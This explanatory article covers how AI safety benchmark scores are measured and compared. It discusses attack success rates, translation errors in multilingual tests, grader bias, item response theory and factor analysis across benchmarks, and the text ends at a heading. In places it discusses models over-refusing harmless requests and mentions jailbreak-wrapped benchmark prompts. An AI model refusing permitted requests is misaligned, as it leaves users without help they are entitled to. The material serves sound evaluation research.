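# Comparing AI safety benchmark scores across policies, languages and groups of people

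## What does a safety score measure, and when can two scores be compared?

A safety benchmark is a standard test for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a fixed set of prompts and a rule for marking the responses. Researchers send every prompt to the model, and a grader labels each response safe or unsafe. The grader may be a person, a simple program that looks for refusal phrases, or a second language model. The model's pass rate is the share of its responses labelled safe. Companies report pass rates in the documents that accompany new models, and researchers use them to rank models.

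An item is a prompt together with the rule for marking the response. For example, a prompt might ask how to start a stranger's car without the key, and the model passes if it refuses and fails if it explains how. Other items test for over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Such an item might ask how to kill a frozen program on a computer, and the model passes by answering. A model that refused everything would pass the first item and fail the second, so a careful developer reports both results, since an average could hide a difference between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

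Many papers count failures instead of passes. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe response, so a model that responds safely to 90% of them has an attack success rate of 10%. Some papers call this the jailbreak success rate, where a jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals.

### From the score to the property behind it

People use a safety test to learn how a model will respond to harmful requests beyond the prompts in the test. No one can observe that tendency directly. Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with intelligence and shyness. They call the hidden property a construct and treat test answers as evidence about it. Construct validity is how well a test captures the construct it is meant to capture. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for the release of item-by-item benchmark results,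 traces this idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955.

For a benchmark of harmful requests, the construct is readiness to refuse them. A model's position on this construct is called its ability, written θ. The word "ability" comes from school testing and is slightly misleading here, because a model with high θ refuses harmful requests more readily but need not be skilled at anything. Using the term "construct" doesn't commit anyone to a view about machine minds. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about underlying psychological states.

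Inferring a construct from a score requires an argument. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why using the example of a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor must also infer something about patients outside the trial and judge that three-year survival is the right measure. Interpreting attack success rates requires the same two steps. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a comparison of two rates is sound if the quantities behind them are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

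Published comparisons break both conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed one that compared an attack success rate of 0.89 with a rival method's rate of 0.31 on the same model. The higher rate came from sampling 392 responses to each prompt and picking the one most likely to count as unsafe, while the lower rate used a single response. If a model gives an unsafe response to a prompt 1% of the time, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The two rates measure different things, so even the most careful grading would not have made them comparable.

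Problems with validity are harder to notice, and they often lie in the prompts themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of the full set when researchers entered the prompts as written. These rates partly reflected a willingness to answer ordinary questions, but someone who saw only the rates would think the models were very unsafe.

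A pass rate also poorly predicts how often users will see unsafe text. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiplied failure rates by how often each kind of request appears in a large collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of prompts for sexual content (about 81%) and prompts on violence and extremism (85%). But users ask for sexual content far more often, so the estimated exposure was roughly 1.2% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism. The tenfold gap is rough because the conversations are not a representative sample of users, but it still shows that a pass rate describes behaviour on a chosen set of prompts and doesn't measure how much harm results.

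### Measurement invariance

When do two scores reflect the same construct on the same scale? The standard answer in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, is a condition called measurement invariance. Test-takers with equal ability must have equal chances of each response, whatever group they belong to and whichever version of the test they take. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against evaluating AI systems with tests built for humans, give the formal definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. In the notation used here it reads:

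P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

X stands for the responses to the items, and the vertical bar means "given". Once θ is known, knowing the group must not help predict the responses. For example, if models at some level of θ have a 70% chance of passing an item in English, models at that level must also have a 70% chance of passing it in Thai.

The condition does not require the groups to score equally well. To see why, split a group's pass rate on an item into its ingredients:

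P(pass | group) = Σ P(pass | θ, group) × P(θ | group), summed over the levels of θ

The last factor describes how ability is distributed within the group. If one group really is less ready to refuse, this factor differs between groups. The factor before it describes how the item behaves at a given ability, and a difference there comes from the test. Under invariance, the item behaves identically in every group, so any gap in pass rates must come from a difference in θ. Without invariance, groups of equal ability can have different pass rates. Equal scores don't prove safety either, because a real difference and a fault in the test can cancel out.

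Invariance is therefore necessary for comparing groups, as Sühr and colleagues stress. They add that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct itself differs between the groups. Statistics alone will not always show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the test items.

### How a score can fall while behaviour stays the same

Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful prompts in English and a model refuses 90 of them. A translator then puts the prompts into another language and mistakenly turns ten of the refused prompts into harmless questions. The model answers these ten, as it should, and treats the other 90 prompts as before, refusing 80 and complying with ten. But the marking rule is unchanged from the English version, so any answer to the ten mistranslated prompts counts as unsafe. The pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, and the attack success rate doubles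 from 10% to 20%.

The model's readiness to refuse harmful requests, θ in the formula, is the same in both languages, but the chance of passing has fallen sharply on ten items. Invariance fails for those ten items only. Without them, the model passes 80 of 90 items, or 89%, in either language.

A model whose safeguards really were weaker in translation could also score 80, by complying with ten more requests that were still harmful. Telling the two cases apart requires reading the item-by-item responses next to the translated prompts. Collecting more prompts would not help, since a benchmark of 1,000 prompts with 100 such translation errors would give the same wrong score of 80%, only with a narrower margin of error. The errors can also distort the ranking of models. A second model might pass the same 90% of items in English but refuse anything that faintly resembles a crime. It would refuse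 the ten harmless questions as well, keep its 90%, and appear ten points safer only because it over-refuses.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found such errors in MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Six of the prompts whose difficulty shifted most were severely mistranslated, including one in which hot-wiring a car had become warming a car. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 pairs of prompts and found notable translation problems or worse in 11%, though only 40 pairs, about 4%, were poor or unintelligible. The worked example therefore exaggerates the usual damage, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these language-specific shifts across the whole benchmark. Separately from translation quality, the paper reports that a language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts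 as benign or mostly harmless.

### What people compare

Comparing scores across languages is one case of a wider type of comparison, in which the same model takes two versions of a test. In education, different pupils usually take each version. When a school test exists in French and German, French pupils take one version and German pupils the other, so a gap in the averages may come from the translation or from the schools. A language model can take every version, so researchers can compare its responses prompt by prompt, without differences between test-takers affecting the comparison.

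That is an advantage, but a single model may still have a different θ in each language. Its training may have taught it to refuse much more thoroughly in English than in Swahili. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) raises this as a difficulty for the classical tests for biased items, which match test-takers of equal ability across groups. It is unclear what counts as equal ability when the language itself affects performance.

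A safety test also changes with the safety policy, the written rules for which requests a model should refuse and which it should answer. If one company forbids help with campaign material and another allows it, the same prompt calls for a refusal under one policy and an answer under the other. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI scores responses by whether they contain output that its own policies disallow. It chose hard prompts, built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Comparing such a rate with one from Anthropic's tests would compare two policies and two sets of prompts as well as two models.

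Another type of comparison keeps the model and the language fixed and changes only who the prompt is about. A researcher might request a demeaning joke about a member of one religion, then repeat the request with only the religion changed. The "group" is now part of the prompt rather than a trait of the test-taker, so a failure of invariance means something different. A mistranslation is an error to remove, but a model that refuses one joke and writes the other may be treating the groups unequally, which is what the researcher set out to detect. This interpretation holds only if the two requests are equally harmful, and they often aren't when they involve slurs or stereotypes.

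The most familiar comparison is between different models on the same test. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly refused fewer harmless ones. Because the same developer made both models, policy differences are much less of a problem, but the grader may still treat the two models' responses differently.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this can matter. Let α be the true share of unsafe responses, TPR the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and FPR the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The attack success rate one should expect is then

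TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two equally safe systems can get different scores from a grader that is equally accurate on both. Suppose each system gives unsafe responses half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, it catches 76% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones, so it is expected to flag 46% of all responses as unsafe. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it is expected to flag 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of errors. These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two graders often mistook one form of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

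### How far benchmark builders apply measurement theory

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail outcomes, 81% cover only risks known and defined in advance, and 68% test single exchanges rather than conversations. Only 38% ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. That last figure is the most worrying for comparing scores, because if a benchmark doesn't clearly define what counts as harm, nobody can check whether a translation or a new policy has kept the same definition.

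Some of the other common practices are less of a problem here. Pass-or-fail marks don't distinguish a mild lapse from a disastrous one, but the statistical models that estimate ability and item difficulty work well with them. And 89% of the benchmarks use fixed data, which makes it easy to give many models the same items. Tables showing how each model responded to each item are harder to find. Developers and leaderboards mostly publish totals, which Jiang and colleagues liken to reporting an exam average without the evidence needed to judge the questions.

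The review does not report how many of the 210 benchmarks had been tested for invariance, because its authors did not code for this, and they describe their other counts as indicative trends. The closest available evidence covers only languages. In November 2026, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had systematically applied tests of invariance across languages to benchmarks for language models. However, a study by Zhang and colleagues, published in May 2026, had already looked for safety prompts whose difficulty changes from one language to another, so this work is at a very early stage.

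## How does item response theory separate a model's ability from an item's difficulty?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of test items from the same responses. Examiners use it for the GRE and the GMAT, two admission tests for graduate study. On a safety benchmark it starts from a table with one row for each language model and one column for each item, where 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a fail. Here is a made-up example:

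| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Items 3 and 4 have the same pass rate, since one model passed each. But A, the strongest model, passed item 3 and failed item 4. Item 3 looks like a hard item that only a very cautious model gets right, while item 4 may measure something else, or C may have passed it by luck. This is why *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) rejects an item's failure rate as a measure of its difficulty. The rate shows how many models fail but doesn't reflect how capable they are. Estimating the items' difficulties requires the models' abilities, and vice versa, so fitting an IRT model means estimating both from the whole table.

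A row can represent a language model combined with other software. In tests of AI agents, the Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model and its scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors) as one test-taker, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold. By the same logic, a chatbot with a safety filter is a different test-taker from the same model without the filter.

### The one-parameter and two-parameter models

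The simplest version gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(pass) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability θ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The chance rises to 73% when θ is one unit above b and falls to 27% when it is one unit below.

Subtracting an item's difficulty, b, from a model's ability, θ, separates the two. The odds of passing, meaning the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail, equal e^(θ − b). When two language models take the same item, b cancels from the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities. For example, on an item with b = 0, a model at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of passing and a model at θ = 0 has a 50% chance. On an item with b = 2, their chances are 27% and 12%. The gap shrinks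 from 23 percentage points to 15, but the first model's odds are about 2.7 times the second's on both items. Likewise, when one model takes two items, θ cancels and the ratio of its odds depends only on the difference in difficulty.

This version, also known as the Rasch model, assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination a:

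P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 1.5, a model at θ = 1 passes an item with b = 0 82% of the time and an item with b = 2 18% of the time. With a = 0.5, it passes them 62% and 38% of the time. Suppose two models both have θ = 1 and take only items with a = 1.5, but the first model's items all have b = 0 and the second's all have b = 2. Their pass rates would be 82% and 18%, and anyone comparing the raw scores would think the first model was far safer. Estimating ability with the item parameters included would give the same θ for both.

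Discrimination also affects the estimate of difficulty. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 70% of models pass each of two items. The item with discrimination a = 1.5 has a difficulty b of about −0.8, while the item with a = 0.5 has a difficulty of about −1.8, because a flatter curve falls from 70% to 50% over a wider range of abilities. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that b becomes an unstable extrapolation as a approaches zero. A very large positive or negative difficulty can therefore mean that the item hardly distinguishes between models.

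A three-parameter model adds a floor c, for test-takers who pass by guessing:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The guessing parameter c, which sets the lowest chance of a correct answer, would be about 0.25 on a multiple-choice question with four options. Models don't refuse by guessing, but a lenient grader can produce a similar floor by passing some unsafe responses whatever the model's ability. A four-parameter IRT model also adds a ceiling below 100%.

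Some graders use more than two labels, such as full compliance, partial help and refusal. For these, the graded response model, which Demirkaya, Wei and Johnson (2025) trace to a 1969 paper by Samejima, gives each item one discrimination and a separate difficulty for each step up the scale. Suppose an item has a = 1.5, with b = 0 for the step from compliance to partial help and b = 2 for the step from partial help to refusal. A model at θ = 1 then has an 82% chance of either giving partial help or refusing, and an 18% chance of refusing. Subtracting gives an 18% chance of full compliance and a 64% chance of partial help.

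Studies of safety benchmarks have mostly reduced graded scores to pass or fail. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks. Where a language model had graded the responses, they counted only the highest safety category as a pass, so that all six benchmarks had pass-or-fail scores.

### Estimating the items first and the abilities second

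If a model's ability were known, the probability of its whole row of responses would be a simple product. Write P for each item it passed and 1 − P for each item it failed, then multiply. Call the result L(θ). Since θ is unknown, the method of marginal maximum likelihood averages L(θ) over all the abilities the model might have, weighted by how common each is assumed to be:

∫ L(θ) φ(θ) dθ

Here φ is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each language model contributes one such average, and a computer searches for the values of a and b that maximize the product of these averages. The usual algorithm starts with rough guesses for a and b and calculates how probable each level of θ is for each language model, given its row. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate a and b, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

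Takayama and Shimizu instead estimate every ability and every item parameter together. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, avoid that method because each extra language model adds another unknown ability, and the item estimates are not guaranteed to converge on the right values no matter how many models are added. Averaging over the abilities, θ, removes those unknowns but requires assuming a shape for their distribution.

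That assumption often fails for people. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, refitted 504 sets of human test and survey data with a flexible distribution shape and found skewed, heavy-tailed and sometimes many-peaked distributions. Using the flexible shape also changed the item estimates in some data sets. The problem may be worse for language models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered, and that benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more items than human tests.

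With the item parameters fixed, the second stage finds the θ that makes L(θ) × φ(θ) largest. Spagliardi and colleagues do this by starting at θ = 0 and moving until the following expression reaches zero:

−θ + Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ))

The sum runs over the items, and xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Passing an item the model was likely to fail raises the estimate, and failing an easy item lowers it. The term −θ comes from the bell curve and pulls the estimate towards the average.

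Suppose a model passes an item with b = 0 and fails one with b = 2, both with a = 1.5. The responses alone would put its ability halfway between the two difficulties, at θ = 1. Starting from 0, the first step moves the estimate to 0.41 and the second settles it at 0.40. The estimate stays well below 1 because two responses are weak evidence against the assumption that most models are near the average. If the model instead passed ten items like the first and failed ten like the second, the estimate would rise to 0.87.

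Each response is weighted by the item's discrimination. The one-parameter model gives every item the same weight, so B and C in the table above would get the same θ. Under the two-parameter model, C would probably get a lower θ because its second pass was on an item that the strongest model failed. When every model has answered every item, the weighting rarely changes the ranking much. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between estimated abilities and ordinary pass rates on all six benchmarks. IRT is more useful for learning about the items and for comparing models that took different ones.

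The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, typically by setting the mean ability of the cohort (the set of models used to estimate the item parameters) to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A model with θ = 1 is then one standard deviation above that cohort's average. Two separate fits can both yield θ = 1 for models that behave very differently, unless shared items or models are used to put both fits on the same scale.

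### What the models assume

With a single θ, the two-parameter model implies that a language model with higher ability has a higher chance of passing every item than one with lower ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, show how this can fail on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of reasoning. Two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy did better on ordering adjectives and Smaug did better on logical deduction, a difference that a single number cannot represent. The same problem arises in safety benchmarks if, for instance, one model handles violence well and another handles fraud well.

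Multiplying the probabilities to get L(θ) also requires the responses to be independent once θ is fixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists common violations, including paraphrased items, items that share a passage and items that reward the same trick. These violations occur even when a language model starts each conversation afresh, because they come from what the items have in common, not from memory. If a benchmark wraps 50 harmful requests in the same jailbreak, a model trained to recognize that jailbreak may refuse all 50. The calculation will treat these refusals as 50 separate pieces of evidence, making the estimate of θ look much more precise than it is.

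The remaining assumption is that the chance of passing only rises with ability. This is plausible for arithmetic, but more refusal isn't always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the assumption is unsuited to propensities, their term for systematic tendencies in behaviour, because too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. They replace the single rising curve with the product of a rising curve and a falling one:

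P(pass) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The chance of passing is high between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and falls on both sides. The factor A and an adjustment to a bring the peak to 100% and keep the chance near 50% at the two limits. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average value, $15, but a very risk-averse model takes the $10 and a very risk-seeking one takes the 1% chance of $500. If u goes to infinity, the falling part of the curve disappears and the ordinary two-parameter model remains.

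Whether safety items need the two-sided curve depends on how the benchmark scores responses. On clearly harmful prompts, every refusal earns a pass, so the chance of passing rises with readiness to refuse, whereas on over-refusal items it falls. Researchers can fit the over-refusal items separately and count an answer as a pass, so that θ on that benchmark means readiness to answer, but they can't put both kinds of item on one scale with positive discriminations. The two-sided curve fits better when only a narrow range of responses is acceptable. For example, if someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a good reply names them as a warning but gives no instructions for making a toxic gas. A model fails the user if it either refuses or gives those instructions.

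The evidence for that curve so far comes from other tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 set each item's limits by following a written guide, so the limits did not depend on a cohort. When instructions pushed twelve models towards one extreme or the other, the estimated θ mostly moved the same way, with correlations of 0.9 or more for most combinations of model and tendency.

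A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to 28 tendencies, which do not include readiness to refuse harmful requests. The limits are rough. When a second language model rated the items on a seven-level scale without seeing the intended limits, it matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

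### A calibration on 192 language models

The largest application of IRT to safety benchmarks so far is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a team of two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute. They ran 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The models ranged from one billion parameters to about a trillion and included both downloadable and proprietary systems. After dropping items with no valid responses and items on which every model got the same result, they had 5,067 left:

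| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model trained for grading | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
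| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | Search for set phrases | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Telling the truth | Program that scores similarity | 817 |

They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, so each language model got up to eight ability estimates rather than one for overall safety. On OR-Bench-Hard, a language model passed an item by answering it. The separate fits didn't show how many distinct properties the benchmarks measure, so the team later examined this with a factor analysis.

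Each model responded to each item once at zero temperature, a setting at which it should always pick its most likely next word. A single response can't show how often the model would pass on repeated tries, so a predicted chance of 82% is best read as meaning that about 82% of the models in the cohort with that ability should pass. Zero temperature also doesn't remove all randomness. When the team collected responses again from the same services, the marks changed on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording could push a similarity score across the pass mark.

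The evidence for choosing the two-parameter model was mixed. Estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and a statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared the models using AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward a closer fit and penalize extra parameters. The two-parameter model had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, but the one-parameter model had the better BIC on every benchmark except Health-ORSC.

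AIC and BIC disagree because they penalize extra parameters by different amounts. On OR-Bench-Hard, the team's figures imply that letting the discriminations vary improved the fit by about 3,420 points on the scale that both criteria use, but it also added a parameter for each of 1,318 items. The AIC penalty is 2 points per parameter, or about 2,640 in all, so the two-parameter model has the better AIC. The BIC penalty per parameter is the logarithm of the number of test-takers, here about 5.1 points. The total is roughly 6,740, which exceeds the improvement in fit, so the simpler model has the better BIC.

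Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to this heavy penalty and don't treat it as real evidence that the items discriminate equally. They are probably right. If all the items discriminated equally, chance should improve the fit by only about one point per extra parameter, or 1,320 in total, far less than the observed 3,420. But it is much easier to show that discriminations differ than to measure each one well, and about 170 language models is a small sample for estimating more than a thousand discriminations.

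Adding a floor to the model improved AIC only on HarmBench, where the team suspects a lenient grader. Adding a ceiling did not improve AIC on any benchmark, and on several benchmarks the four-parameter model fit worse than the three-parameter model. That should be impossible, because the larger model contains the smaller one, so the search for the best parameter values must have failed.

Even the two-parameter fit was unstable at first. If an item splits the cohort perfectly, with every stronger model passing and every weaker one failing, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination, a, grows without limit. If nearly every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty can fall towards minus infinity. Both problems are more likely with a small cohort. To restrain the estimates, the team added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that count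 as extra evidence. A log-normal prior kept the discriminations positive and made extreme ones unlikely, and a normal prior discouraged extreme values of the term that sets each item's difficulty.

They tested the remedy by randomly splitting the language models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination the items kept in the second. Averaged over ten splits, the items kept 28% on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors, compared with 68% and 76% with priors.

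Some decline is inevitable, because picking the items with the highest estimates also picks those whose estimates were most inflated by chance. A loss of 72% means that most of the apparent discrimination of AdvBench's top items was due to chance. It also weakens the tenfold spread as an argument for the two-parameter model, because noise widens any spread of estimates. Even with priors, the top items lost about a third of their discrimination in the second half, so anyone choosing items for a short test should expect them to discriminate less well among new models.

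### Language models as test-takers

IRT estimates can be unreliable when only a few language models take a test, whereas human tests often have thousands of test-takers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives 200 test-takers as the usual minimum for a stable two-parameter fit. It reports that a fit with 15 language models did not converge and gave abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) found standard IRT estimates of difficulty and discrimination unusable even with 50 language models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of language models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its responses but does not increase the number of test-takers.

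The order of item difficulties is more stable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) refitted its item response model using random subsets of 25%, 50% and 75% of its language models and found little change in which questions ranked as hardest. Paquin and Jain divided 1,000 language models into two halves, and the difficulties of 14,042 questions estimated from each half correlated at 0.992. However, random halves of one collection contain similar kinds of model, so their agreement shows that the estimates are stable for that collection, but not whether the same items would be hard for a new generation of models.

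Many of the models tested are also related to one another. The 1,000 models that Paquin and Jain took from a public leaderboard include 869 distinct ones and only 50 combinations of family and size. In the cohort of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models come from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI. Some models from different companies are related too, since Nvidia, DeepSeek and Nous Research each contributed at least one built on Meta's Llama. Models with a common origin may share quirks unrelated to θ. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band when plotted by ability and average score. Treating related models as independent makes the item estimates look more certain than they are.

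There is also no defined population of models to draw a fair sample from, whereas a school examiner can sample from all the pupils in a given year. The 192 models were those available through one online service, and they include coding assistants, role-playing models and Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe, not to chat. Adding 50 more role-playing models would shift the average ability and therefore the zero of the scale.

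For safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues say that item parameters are specific to the models evaluated, and they advise against interpreting them as intrinsic properties of the items. Textbooks, by contrast, present independence from the sample as a main advantage of IRT, and *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) repeats the claim that an item's characteristics do not depend on who took the test.

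The two positions are compatible. If a new cohort is one unit higher in ability but otherwise responds in the same way, every difficulty drops by one unit, and shifting one scale brings it back in line with the other. The textbook claim holds in this case, but it fails if some items change and others don't. AdvBench dates from 2023, and developers may since have trained their models on its prompts or on close copies. Its items would then become easier relative to those of a newer benchmark, and shifting the whole scale could not correct for that. As Takayama and Shimizu note, the claim that item parameters carry over to other test-takers assumes measurement invariance, which researchers have to check.

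This limits how far anyone can reuse the published item parameters. The cohort of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, but not GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1. In a summary for general readers, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they advise that future models and new settings will need their own calibration.

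## Do safety benchmarks measure one thing or several?

Before comparing abilities estimated on different benchmarks, researchers need to know whether the benchmarks measure the same property. A formula can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both measure temperature, but no formula can convert temperature to humidity. Similarly, two benchmarks that measure readiness to refuse can share a scale even if their zeros and units differ. If one measures readiness to refuse and the other measures knowledge of facts, two models can be equal on the first and far apart on the second, and no rescaling will remove the gap. Measurement invariance has the same requirement, since matching test-takers on θ makes sense only if θ is the same property on both versions of the test.

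### How factor analysis counts dimensions

Factor analysis models the correlations between test scores, which run from −1 to 1, as the result of a few hidden factors. Each test has a loading on each factor, which is the strength and direction of the link between them. With a single factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.2, a single factor can't fully explain the scores.

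Eigenvalues describe how the variation in scores is spread over independent directions. For two tests with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. At r = 0.89 they are 1.89 and 0.11, so one direction carries nearly 95% of the variation. At r = 0 both are 1, so each direction carries half the variation. At r = −0.89 the eigenvalues are again 1.89 and 0.11, because one test is close to a reversed copy of the other. Two tests can therefore measure mostly one dimension even when high scores on one tend to go with low scores on the other.

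Adding factors always improves the fit, so researchers need rules for when to stop. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factor model fits than a model with no correlations, and the usual minimum is 0.95. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the eigenvalues of the same rank in random datasets of the same size.

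### Two or three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied these methods to eight abilities, using the 134 of their 192 language models that had a valid mark on every item the team kept. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fit badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, and the team adopted the three-factor solution.

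The first factor is called refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which test refusal of harmful requests, load on one end of it. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests, loads on the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and each correlates with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. The second factor, truthfulness, comes from TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). The third, contextual harm, comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC and correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

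The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for a second. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and the RMSEA did not indicate a close fit for any number of factors. The high CFI is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a three-factor model has 21 free parameters to fit only 28 correlations.

As a check, the team fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly to the individual responses. It gives each language model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them. With two dimensions,

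P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where d sets how easy the item is overall. The team then tested how well the fitted items predicted the responses of language models left out of the fit. On a logarithmic scale, a second dimension improved the prediction by 14,718 points, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC, the criterion with the heavier penalty for extra parameters, favoured two dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accordingly treat "at least two" as the robust result and say that they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

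They also warn that the factor names summarize which benchmarks go together and are not validated constructs. The name "contextual harm" calls for particular caution. AdvBench shares this factor with Health-ORSC, although one would expect it to group with HarmBench because it consists of direct harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by searching for set phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words would lose marks on both, which could produce a shared factor unrelated to context or harm. Regrading both sets of responses with a language model would test this.

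### What happens to an average

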